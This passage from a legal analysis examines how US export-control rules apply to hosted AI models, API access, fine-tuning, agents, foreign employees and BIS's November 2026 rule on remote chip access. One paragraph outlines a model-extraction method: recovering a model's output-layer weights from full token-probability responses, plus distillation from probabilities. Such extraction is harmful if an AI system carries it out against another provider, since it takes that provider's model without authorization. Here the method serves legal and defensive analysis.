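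The comparison doesn't help with users abroad, because sending object code to Toronto is an ordinary export, however hard the program is to reverse-engineer. For those users, Anthropic has to rely on the simpler point that it sent them no part of the model in any form.

### From a prompt to a copy

The cases below assume that the model is a controlled item and that its provider has no license. The last column shows how settled each answer is under the rules as of early December 2026.

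| Case | Has the provider exported or released the model? | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt from Toronto to a model in Virginia | No | Contested since June 2026, but the text favors this answer |
| An API that returns token probabilities | Usually not, though systematic extraction of weights might be a release | Contested |
| A fine-tuning service that keeps the tuned model in Virginia | No | Contested in the same way as the Toronto prompt |
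| A foreign employee in the United States who can read the weights | Yes, once the employee reads or copies enough of them, if they are technology | Mostly clear |
| Weights copied to a server abroad | Yes | Clear, apart from one argument about encryption |
| An agent that returns controlled source code | No, but the code itself is an export or a release | Clear for the code |

Rozenshtein thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export, and the Toronto prompt is the most obvious example of remote use. The government's case is even weaker if the same customer sends the prompt from Seattle, because an ordinary reply reveals no technology or source code.

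Whether access to a model counts as releasing it is a closer question when the API returns token probabilities. Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The parcel was" and gives "late" a probability of 0.70, "lost" 0.25 and "damaged" 0.05. Most users see only one word, but a customer whose API returns probabilities sees all three numbers and can train a second model to match them. If p(w) is the original's probability for a word w and q(w) is the copy's, the customer adjusts the copy to reduce −Σ p(w) log q(w), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Each reply therefore gives the customer more information for training the copy than a single word would.

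That is still distillation, with the same legal weaknesses. But probabilities can also disclose something about the weights themselves. In the last step of a typical language model, the computer multiplies a list of perhaps 10,000 internal numbers by a large table of weights to produce a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Every set of scores is a combination of the table's 10,000 columns. A customer who collected somewhat more than 10,000 complete and varied sets could work out how many columns there are and recover the table, up to an unknown change of coordinates. An API that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens makes this much harder.

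A customer who did this would have learned something about the model's weights, which fits the word "reveals" fairly well. But one layer is not the whole model, so the government would still have to show that the recovered numbers are controlled technology by themselves. It also wouldn't mean that every customer who sees probabilities has received a release, because many use them only to judge how confident the model is. A rule limiting how many probabilities an API may return would address the risk far better than a ban on foreign customers.

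With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a modified version of the model on them. The upload is an import into the United States, and BIS confirmed in 2016 that the EAR do not control imports. If the tuned version stays on the provider's server, the customer can use a more useful model but still has no copy of it. This is not an export even if the customer is the only one allowed to use the tuned version, because BIS treats a transfer of control as an export for spacecraft but not for software or technology.

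If the customer downloads the whole tuned model, the provider has exported it. Some services leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, and a customer might download only the additions. BIS's treatment of modified products offers a rough guide. In its example, a company adapts a civil aircraft switch for military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only the additional technology needed for the military version gets the military classification. By analogy, the additional weights would be a separate item, and sending them would not export the original weights.

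Foreign employees are a harder case for the company than customers. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to model weights is probably a release of technology. An employee who never uses their permission has only potential access, and one who glances at a screen full of numbers may learn nothing, but neither point covers a researcher whose job is to work with the weights. If the company gives the researcher a password to encrypted weights, knowing the researcher will use it to read or copy them, section 734.19(a) requires authorization for the password too. An employee who can run the model but can't open the weight files is closer to a customer.

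The result would change if the weights counted as part of a program in object code. Under an ordinary control that varies by country, the employee's latest citizenship or permanent residency would also matter, so someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. This rule made no difference under the June order.

When a provider copies weights from Virginia to Frankfurt, an item has left the United States. The provider might argue that the encryption exclusion covers the copying, because BIS allows the sender and the recipient to be the same person and lets the recipient decrypt files inside its own security boundary in one country. That argument has some basis in the text if the provider runs the Frankfurt site itself and no outside company holds the keys. But the exclusion does not cover running the weights, and if encrypting the files had been enough, companies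 would hardly have needed BIS's 2025 license exception for their own data centers abroad.

The government might also argue that a German company becomes a new end user when it starts sending prompts to the Frankfurt server, and that this change is an in-country transfer. It could not make that argument about a model in Virginia. BIS's 2014 opinion on software hosted abroad said that such use was not a *reexport*, which is a slightly different question. The provider probably remains the end user, because BIS elsewhere describes an end user as someone who both receives and uses the item. Still, a provider that needed a license to send the weights to Frankfurt has reason to check the license conditions carefully, because the standard first condition on BIS licenses forbids in-country transfers that BIS has not authorized.

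An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by writing a program, testing it and sending back the files. If an agent in Virginia sends controlled source code to a customer in Toronto, that is an export because software has crossed the border. If the customer is a Canadian in Seattle, it is also an export, because the provider has released source code in a written exchange. If the agent sends only a compiled program, the Toronto delivery is still an export, but the Seattle delivery is not, because of the exclusion for object code.

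It is less clear who needs the license. The provider's server sent the code, but the customer asked for it, and section 734.15(b) applies to people who cause a release to themselves. Under BIS's early cloud opinions, the provider could argue that the customer was the exporter. That argument is more plausible when the agent retrieves code the customer had stored than when the model writes new code from a one-line request. In either case, the license would be for the code and would give Commerce no reason to treat the model as having left Virginia.

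## Can BIS restrict the service through its rules on end uses and US persons?

To require a license for exporting Fable 5, Commerce has to identify an item in the service and show that the item left the country or that a foreign person learned it. ECRA lets Commerce skip both steps by regulating what an American company does for a customer instead of what the company sends, but only for a short list of purposes.

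### The power over conduct

Section 4812(a)(2) of title 50 requires the President to control "the activities of United States persons, wherever located, relating to specific" weapons, facilities and foreign services. The clause doesn't mention items or exports, so it can apply to an American engineer who flies to Iran and repairs a missile's guidance system with local tools, even if the engineer brings no American parts or drawings.

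BIS restricted activities of this kind well before ECRA. It did so in 1991 to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the president directed it to continue in a 1994 executive order, according to the history in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). In ECRA, Congress wrote the power into statute and added "foreign military intelligence services" to the list. In December 2022 it changed that phrase to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services," an amendment that Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Proposes Security Changes* traces to Senator Ron Wyden. The list now covers ordinary armies, secret police forces and civilian spy agencies as well as military intelligence bodies such as Russia's GRU.

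BIS has used only part of this power. The table compares the statute with the August 2026 text of section 744.6 of the EAR, from eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*.

| What Congress listed | What section 744.6 covers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Designing, making, operating or maintaining them | Every country except those on an exempt list |
| Missiles | The same activities | Countries in two groups, one of them for missile concerns |
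| Chemical or biological weapons | The same activities | Anywhere |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | The same activities, plus moving a plant | Outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on these materials |
| Foreign maritime nuclear projects | Nothing | Nowhere |
| Foreign military, security or intelligence services | Military-intelligence end uses and end users only | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and countries under terrorism-related controls or a US embargo |

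BIS can change which countries its restrictions cover, one country at a time. For example, it lifted the missile restrictions on the United Arab Emirates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*.

The table does not include cyberattacks, although they were the government's main worry in June. If a criminal gang in Toronto uses a model to break into banks, the model's American provider does not violate section 744.6. BIS could not change that by amending the section, because Congress did not list such crimes either. BIS's power over conduct covers help with hacking only when the help is connected to a listed weapon, project or foreign service.

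### What counts as support

Section 744.6 applies to US persons, which BIS defines to include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone physically in the United States. Anthropic and a Canadian engineer working in Seattle are both US persons under this definition, though the engineer is also a foreign person under the deemed export rule.

A US person needs a license to "support" anything in the table's middle column. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed end use or end user. BIS's examples include financing, storing and freight forwarding, but BIS says the list is not complete. A company that answers API requests for a paying customer is performing both a contract and a service.

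BIS accepted in 2009, and repeated in 2024, that the rule can apply even if the provider sends the customer nothing subject to the EAR. The arguments over weights, outputs, inspection and release therefore do not affect whether it applies. A provider that knowingly answers questions for the GRU needs a license even if it exports nothing.

The wording has also become broader. The version BIS quoted in its 2009 letter covered services that would "directly assist" weapons work, while the current text covers those that "may assist or benefit" it. For the weapons categories, the benefit must still go to the design, production or upkeep of the weapon, so the rule probably doesn't cover translating a missile factory's staff menus. For military intelligence, benefiting the organization is enough, so the rule would cover a model that sorts the GRU's routine e-mail.

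The rule's main limit is that it requires knowledge, which here too includes awareness of a high probability that the relevant facts exist. A provider does not violate the rule by serving a customer it has no reason to suspect.

Two smaller limits could matter to an AI company. BIS does not require a license for conduct that another department already licenses or prohibits, so a provider that helps a foreign army operate weapons on the US Munitions List would probably have to deal with the State Department instead. BIS also wrote in 2024 that, under a "longstanding" policy, the restrictions do not apply to activities relating to published information. A company that hosts an open-weight model might try to rely on this policy, because anyone can download the weights. But its customer is also buying computing time, which is not published information. The current rules also expressly exclude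 published material only from a set of chip-related restrictions, not from the general prohibitions.

A provider that needs a license is unlikely to get one. BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications for military-intelligence support, and it denies applications in the weapons categories if the support would make a "material contribution."

### The wider rules that BIS proposed in 2024

On July 29, 2024, BIS proposed to use much more of the authority Congress had given it. US persons would have needed a license to support the armed forces of Macau and the Group D:5 countries, or production for those forces. They would also have needed one to support the intelligence agencies of 45 countries, including China and Russia but also Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. BIS would have dropped the word "military" from its definition of an intelligence end user and added private entities that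 perform intelligence functions for a government.

In one example that applies to hosted models, BIS said US persons would need authorization to give these agencies information technology services for "ordinary business activities." An intelligence agency's subscription to a chat model for drafting memos would fit that description, even without evidence that the model helped anyone spy.

A companion proposal covered foreign security services (Justia, *Bureau of Industry and Security July 29, 2024*, 2024). Washington Tariff & Trade Letter called the two proposals the broadest expansion of presidential export control authority since ECRA.

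BIS took comments on the intelligence and military proposal until September 27, 2024, but does not appear to have adopted the expanded US-person rules. The eCFR text in August 2026 still covered only military intelligence, and BIS had last amended the section in January 2025. In November 2026, BIS used section 744.24, the number it had set aside for the new intelligence controls, for its rule on chips in foreign data centers. BIS did not mention any change to the US-person controls in its summary of that rule.

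Section 744.6 therefore doesn't prohibit an American provider from selling API access to China's Ministry of State Security, unless the provider knows that the service would also help a listed weapons program or military intelligence. The ministry is a civilian agency, but US prosecutors have tied it to several large hacking campaigns. Other laws might prevent the sale, but BIS could close the gap in its own rules without new legislation, because Congress gave it the necessary authority in 2022.

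### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

On May 13, 2025, the day Commerce announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how its end-use rules apply to training AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) begins by describing itself as "an update to previous advisory opinions," without naming any of them. BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence work, or work on weapons of mass destruction, in Macau and the countries in Group D:5. It listed three situations that might require a license:

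1. A company exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, for instance to a cloud provider, knowing that the recipient will use them to train models for a party headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.
2. A party abroad already has the chips, and a change of use or user puts them to work on that kind of training.
3. A US person provides support or performs any service, knowing that it will be used for such training or may assist it.

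All three also require knowledge that the *model* will be used for military intelligence or a weapon of mass destruction. BIS put this condition in the sentence before the list, so someone who read only the list might conclude that BIS had restricted all AI training for Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Issues Four Key Updates on Advanced Computing and AI Export Controls* (2025) reads the restrictions more narrowly, as depending on weapons or military-intelligence purposes. This reading is surely correct, because BIS presented the document as an application of part 744, and the sections it cited contain no general ban on training models for Chinese companies.

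The countries in the guidance don't quite match those in the regulation either. Libya is in Group D:5, but section 744.6 doesn't cover Libyan military intelligence. BIS removed Cambodia from Group D:5 but kept controls on its military-intelligence end users, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia*. Where the lists differ, a company should follow the regulation, which BIS did not amend when it issued the guidance.

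BIS's "update" appears to leave its old cloud opinions in place. The first two situations concern chips, which are items under any reading. The third concerns services, and BIS had already said in 2009 that a cloud service could come under the US-person rule. Since then, the rule had expanded to cover military intelligence, and a new use for rented computers had emerged. BIS did not say that a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a machine in Virginia has received an export. If it had thought so, it could have relied on the license requirements for the chips and would have had less need to ask what the provider knew about the finished model.

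With that word, BIS was warning cloud companies that they had been quoting only half of the 2009 letter, the half stating that their service is not subject to the EAR. BIS added that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid a license requirement. It also said that it might put foreign parties that do this kind of training on the Entity List, its list of organizations that face special license requirements, even if they had violated nothing.

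The guidance is about training, so it has little to do with customers who only ask a hosted model questions. It is more relevant to some other uses of providers' services. Fine-tuning fits BIS's description of training, which involves feeding a model large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm improves its performance. A coding agent can write another laboratory's training software. A laboratory that collects a model's answers for distillation is using the service to train its own model. If the provider knows that the new model is for Chinese military intelligence, it needs a license to keep answering, whether or not distillation "releases" the original model's technology.

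### Three customers

Suppose a provider in Virginia sells API access to three foreign customers. None of them receives any model weights, and none of the output they get is controlled technology.

The first customer is a private laboratory in Beijing. The provider's sales team has a copy of the laboratory's contract to analyze satellite images for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, and knows that the laboratory uses the API for that work. The laboratory is probably not a military-intelligence end user, because BIS's current definition covers organizations within the armed services but not their contractors. But the provider's service still benefits the Intelligence Bureau through the laboratory, so the provider has to stop or apply for a license, which BIS will presumably deny. The result would be the same if the laboratory moved to Toronto, because the beneficiary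 would still be in China, or if it hired an American to enter the prompts.

The case is harder if the laboratory also runs a weather app and uses the API only for that app. One could argue that any cheap and useful service indirectly benefits the laboratory's military client. That stretches the meaning of "benefit" considerably, but the phrase "may assist or benefit" is vague enough that a cautious provider would close the account.

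If US intelligence officials know about the contract but the provider doesn't, BIS can tell the provider. Under section 744.6(c), BIS may notify a US person individually that it needs a license because an activity "could involve" support for a listed end use or end user. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must give or direct the notice, which can be made by phone if a written version follows within two working days. BIS could therefore have an account shut off within hours, without issuing a public rule or claiming that access is an export.

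The second customer is a clothing retailer in Hangzhou that uses the model to answer shoppers' e-mails. The provider needs no license under Section 744.6, because the rule does not prohibit serving Chinese companies and clothing retail is not among the activities Congress listed. The 2025 guidance doesn't change that, even if the retailer fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence, because the provider has no reason to think the fine-tuned model will serve military intelligence.

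The government could argue that serving any Chinese company might end up helping a spy, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. This argument is weak as proof of what the provider *knows*, but it is stronger under the notice provision, which requires BIS to say only that an activity could involve support. BIS has used that provision against a whole class of transactions before. In October 2022, it informed all US persons that they needed a license for certain work at advanced chip factories in China and other countries, because the work could support weapons of mass destruction. The requirement applied even at factories that made only phone chips.

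BIS could make a serious legal case for a similar notice about the most capable hosted models and customers in China, but it would be far from certain to win. BIS tied the 2022 notice to particular products and factories. In its current form, the notice covers shipping and servicing but not clerical work, and it exempts many individuals who work for American or allied companies. BIS was able to explain how an advanced chip might end up in a weapons program. It would need a comparable explanation for a hosted model, which would be much easier to give for a defense contractor using the model to find software flaws than for a clothing shop using it to answer customer e-mails.

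The third customer is a subscriber in France who has given the provider an e-mail address and a card number. The nuclear, missile and military-intelligence restrictions do not apply to projects or agencies in France, so the only rule that covers the subscriber's own work there is the worldwide one on chemical and biological weapons. The subscriber could also be working secretly for Russia, but the provider doesn't know of any such work, and not knowing who the subscriber is does not by itself make it highly probable.

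The provider may gain the knowledge that the rule requires through its own monitoring, for example if its filter flags a series of requests about producing a nerve agent and a member of staff reads them. Payments from a company that the US government had publicly named as a GRU front could also give it that knowledge. Without signs of this kind, BIS's existing rule does not restrict the French subscriber's access.

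### A ban on all foreign users

The government could try to restrict the French subscriber's access by adding up small chances across all of a provider's foreign accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that one foreign account in a million belongs to a military-intelligence officer from a listed country, and that a provider has 100 million foreign accounts. The provider should expect about 100 such officers among its customers, and it almost certainly has at least one. In the everyday sense, it *knows* that its service "may assist or benefit" military intelligence. If "service" means the provider's whole business, the provider might need a license for all of it.

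This argument is weak because it treats 100 million contracts as one service. The chance that an intelligence officer uses any single account is 0.0001 percent, which is far from a high probability. Congress also referred to activities relating to "specific" foreign services, which suggests a link to an identifiable body, not just a statistical certainty that one is among the users. The word could merely introduce the list that follows it, however, so it doesn't settle the matter. The same reasoning would also require licenses for e-mail, online maps and video calls, which intelligence officers undoubtedly use.

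The argument also doesn't justify limiting a ban to foreigners. An American in Virginia who secretly works for the GRU benefits it as much as a Russian in Lyon who does the same, and section 744.6 applies equally to both customers. BIS told cloud providers in 2009 that the rule did not require them to ask about nationality. The argument is even weaker as a basis for barring Anthropic's foreign employees, since letting them improve Fable 5's safeguards is not in itself a service to a foreign intelligence agency.

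The grounds that Mayer Brown identifies in the June letter do not include Commerce's power over US persons, and Commerce has not explained its choice of grounds. If it was worried about particular customers, it could have cut off only those customers with a notice under section 744.6(c), without having to argue that access is an export.

Commerce might answer that the dangerous customers are the ones it cannot identify, and that an intelligence officer who loses one account can open another within the hour. This limits what a rule based on known end users can do. BIS could partly address the problem with a broader notice requiring a license before a provider offers a model's most dangerous cyber abilities to any customer whose identity it has not checked. Anonymous access to such abilities arguably "could involve" support for military intelligence, although BIS has never applied the provision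 that broadly. Such a notice would at least restrict access based on anonymity instead of citizenship, and the Toronto hospital could keep its access by proving who it is.

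## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips change?

In November 2026, BIS restricted a cloud service by requiring a license for the chips that run it. BIS did not call the service an export or rely on its power over US persons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a license to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company took delivery elsewhere. But a Chinese laboratory could rent the same chips from a foreign data center that had bought them lawfully. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was studying how common this had become. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), a press release that uses the administration's new name for AI, describes the resulting rule as a way to stop companies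 from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so BIS put it into force before taking public comments, which it is accepting until January 19, 2027.

### A license for the chip because of the customer

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a person to get a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if they know that the chips are going to a data center that will give what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, which includes China.

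Suppose a seller in California ships 2,000 chips to a data center in Norway, knowing that the data center has agreed to rent them to a laboratory in Shenzhen. The chips are commodities and the shipment is an export, so BIS doesn't need to argue that the laboratory has received anything. The cloud contract matters only because renting the chips to the laboratory is a prohibited end use, as using pumps in a chemical weapons plant would be. BIS took a milder form of this approach in 2009, when it limited remote use of computers exported under one license exception.

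The technique also lets BIS restrict companies that its rules on US persons would miss. A Norwegian company with Norwegian staff is not a US person, but the chips in its building remain subject to the EAR, even inside a foreign-made server. BIS normally ignores small amounts of American content in foreign products, but that exception does not apply here, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm lists the covered items as advanced chips, the computers and other products that contain them, and associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered.

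Section 744.24 depends on where a data center's customers have their headquarters, so it can apply to a data center in Oslo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly described the rule as restricting chips for data centers in countries under a US arms embargo. A separate part of the rule does depend on location, requiring a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the reporting conditions are met.

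BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. This is less strict than the presumption of denial that applied to Anthropic's models in June under the military-intelligence provision.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

BIS defines a "significant" volume of computing power as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast a chip can calculate. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations.

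Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas imply nearly the same TPP per chip. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule gave some countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each.

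The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 chips at 15,800 TPP each. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough.

A cluster of this size is small by the standards of leading AI companies. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The cluster could still train smaller models or run a large one for many users, and BIS wrote that it was concerned about both training and running advanced models.

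BIS counts several data centers together toward the threshold if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Suppose a Norwegian company rents Chinese customers 300 H100s at each of three sites. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, but if the sites are networked in this way, the total is about 14.2 million, which exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

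The rule is less clear about how to count several unrelated customers. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, their combined access is 15.8 million TPP, but none of them comes close to 12 million alone. The rule's purpose supports counting each customer separately, since ten unrelated firms with 100 chips each can't train one large model. But a laboratory could get around a per-customer limit by renting through several companies, which may be why BIS requires data centers to check who owns or controls their customers.

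### When the customers change

Suppose the Norwegian data center buys its chips to serve Norwegian banks, and nobody involved expects it to have Chinese customers. The shipment needs no license under section 744.24. A year later the banks stop using the data center, and it offers the Shenzhen laboratory remote access to the same chips.

A change of end use can be an in-country transfer even if the chips stay where they are. If the laboratory would get more than 12 million TPP, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a license first. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. A Norwegian company that buys the chips secondhand may therefore need a US license to sign up a customer from Shenzhen.

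The company could object that the chips' end use hasn't changed, because it provided cloud services before and still does. That objection would have been stronger before BIS wrote the rule. Section 744.24 now distinguishes between serving large D:5 customers and serving others, so switching from one to the other looks like a change of end use. In its May 2025 guidance on AI training, BIS had taken a similar view of chips already abroad.

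Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies are harder for BIS to deal with, because they received their chips before the rule existed and, if they keep the same customers, the chips' use doesn't change. BIS gave these data centers 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue serving those companies. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions."

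That consequence is unusual, because operating without a required license would normally expose a company to civil or criminal penalties. BIS probably chose it because it could not easily identify an export, reexport or transfer for the license to cover. BIS does control whether the data center can get more chips, and a company that wants to replace its equipment in a few years will take that threat seriously. To penalize a data center just for keeping an old customer, BIS would still have to identify a transaction, even if it says it was only giving existing businesses a gentler transition.

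BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose which products a shopper sees or which video plays next, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to rank its products. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, which the data center may find difficult to check because the same chips could also train a language model.

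### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

In the rule, BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that gave companies from D:5 countries or Macau remote access. The firm advises data center operators and chip companies to reassess their enforcement risk. If an earlier arrangement required a license but lacked one, the 90-day period for continuing the service would not necessarily protect the company from penalties for what it had already done.

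The government has some support in how BIS describes the older controls. BIS says that a license was already required to export or transfer advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. If a Norwegian data center ordered 2,000 chips because a Shenzhen laboratory had agreed to rent all of them, the seller arguably exported the chips *for* the laboratory, even though the data center owned them. That argument would be weaker if the data center had bought the chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese firm.

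But BIS also calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls," which suggests that those controls didn't go this far. Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a license. This is probably right for ordinary commercial rentals, but it is slightly too broad, because a US person already needed a license to knowingly provide computing power to Chinese military intelligence.

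People on both sides of the policy debate have also spoken as if the rentals were lawful. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes." According to Rogelberg's *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that remote access was not a loophole but "a feature of the last policy." Neither man was giving a legal opinion, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in the answer. Still, a company accused of violating the old rules could point out that even supporters of the new rule described the earlier practice as a gap in the law.

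### Does using an API count as receiving computing power?

Section 744.24 clearly covers a Chinese laboratory that rents chips abroad and runs its own programs on them. It is less clear whether the section also covers a Chinese company that sends prompts to an American model hosted in Frankfurt. The company doesn't choose what the chips do, but they perform many calculations at its request.

The wording gives the government a reasonable argument that the rule covers API use. BIS refers to "indirect" as well as direct access, and to computing power supplied "to or for" a company. When a Chinese company queries a model hosted in Frankfurt, the chips are in some sense computing for that company. BIS is also concerned about running models as well as training them, and API use involves running a model. The exemption for recommender systems suggests that BIS expected the rule to cover more than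 training.

The argument against applying the rule to API use is that a customer who buys a model's answers has not bought computing power. BIS's stated aim is to keep Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, and ordinary prompts don't let them do that. The recommender exemption doesn't settle whether API use is covered, because a Chinese retailer might run its own recommender on rented chips. The narrower reading seems better for ordinary API use, but the phrase "to or for" leaves enough doubt that a provider with a very large Chinese customer would be wise to ask BIS.

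Even on the broader reading, few customers would reach the threshold. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, which takes about 200 billion operations, and the chips run at 20 percent of their top speed. The 760 H100s could then process about 65 billion tokens a day. A retailer in Hangzhou that used the model to answer 100,000 e-mails a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would need only two or three chips.

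A provider would also have trouble measuring a customer's share, because TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they have done for someone. In its conditions for the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measured a company's computing power by adding up the TPP of the chips it owned. That method also works for a customer that rents a fixed number of chips. But suppose a hosted model runs on 10,000 H100s and one Chinese firm accounts for 5 percent of the traffic. If the provider counts the firm's share of the work, it is supplying the equivalent of 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If it counts every chip that might process one of the firm's prompts, the total is 158 million. That method would put almost any Chinese customer of a large hosted model over the limit, including the retailer, which is a good reason to doubt that BIS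 intended it.

Some AI services look more like renting chips. A provider might reserve 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt for one Chinese customer so that the customer's requests never have to wait. The provider still chooses the model, but the customer has a fixed block of computing power that is easy to measure. Fine-tuning is even more like renting chips, because the chips are changing a model according to the customer's data. If a Chinese company used more than 760 H100s for fine-tuning, the provider would struggle to argue that it was not supplying computing power *for* that company.

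The rule is a more serious problem for Chinese companies that offer their own hosted models. If a Beijing laboratory rents chips in Norway to run its chat service, the data center is supplying computing power to the laboratory, even if the users are in France. But if a French company downloads the laboratory's open-weight model and runs it on chips the company rents, the computing power goes to the French company. The model's Chinese origin doesn't matter in that case, unless the laboratory has some further role.

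### Data centers in the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover a data center in Virginia, even though BIS describes it as covering data centers "wherever located." When Nvidia delivers chips there, the delivery is not an export because the chips aren't leaving the country, and reexports and in-country transfers happen only abroad. Chips made in Taiwan are imports when they arrive in Virginia, and the EAR do not control imports.

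A Chinese company can therefore still rent advanced chips in the United States under this rule. Rogelberg cites estimates from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that American data centers supply about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The group attributes most of that to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, but even 10,000 would have about 360 million TPP, 30 times the threshold that applies abroad.

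BIS may have a good policy reason to restrict a few hundred chips in Norway and leave many thousands in Virginia alone, odd as that seems. Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. If so, American officials may see some advantage in having Chinese companies use computers there.

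How the rule applies to a hosted model therefore depends on where the provider keeps its chips. If an American company runs its model only in Virginia, section 744.24 does not restrict its Chinese customers, however much they use it. If the company sends chips to Frankfurt to run a second copy, it has to consider whether large customers from D:5 countries will receive computing power there. It does not have to consider Canadian customers at either site. Commerce's June order on Fable 5 applied to Canadians in Toronto and Seattle, which the November rule would not have justified.

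### What the rule implies about BIS's authority

The narrowing Wiley sees in BIS's old position on cloud services is mostly practical. A foreign data center that serves large Chinese customers may now need a license to get chips or to use the ones it has. But BIS has not said that the service itself is an export, and the reasoning in its 2009 letter still applies to a customer who logs in to a machine in Virginia.

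Critics of the June order can use the November rule against the government. If giving a foreigner access to a computer's output already exported what runs on the computer, BIS could have restricted Chinese cloud customers everywhere, including in the United States, simply by saying that renting an advanced chip to a Chinese company exports the chip. Instead, it wrote a complicated rule about shipments, end uses and later changes of customer, and left American data centers out. One would expect that approach from an agency that believed remote access was not an export.

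This inference has limits. BIS may choose to regulate less than the law allows, and it said its aim was to address data centers in third countries. The government can also distinguish a chip from a model, because someone who rents a chip learns nothing about how to make one, whereas some of a model's answers might contain controlled technology.

The rule also may not represent BIS's own view of the law. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule has the same legal force whoever drafted it, but its authorship makes it weaker evidence of what BIS's own lawyers think about access to hosted models.

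BIS did not adopt the theory behind the June order in the rule. It removed the control list entry for model weights and did not add a license requirement for using a model through an API. Five months earlier, Commerce had claimed that access to two models required a license. BIS left that claim out of the regulations even while rewriting its rules on AI and remote access, although one could argue that a rule about chips was the wrong place for it.

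BIS could copy the hardware technique to restrict models hosted abroad. It could, for example, require a license for chips going to any foreign data center that will run a model with dangerous cyber abilities for customers whose identities nobody has checked. That would be an end-use control on a commodity, so BIS would not have to prove that the model is an item or that its users receive it. The provider could avoid the requirement by serving the same customers from a data center in the United States.

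## Could a court set aside a restriction on access?

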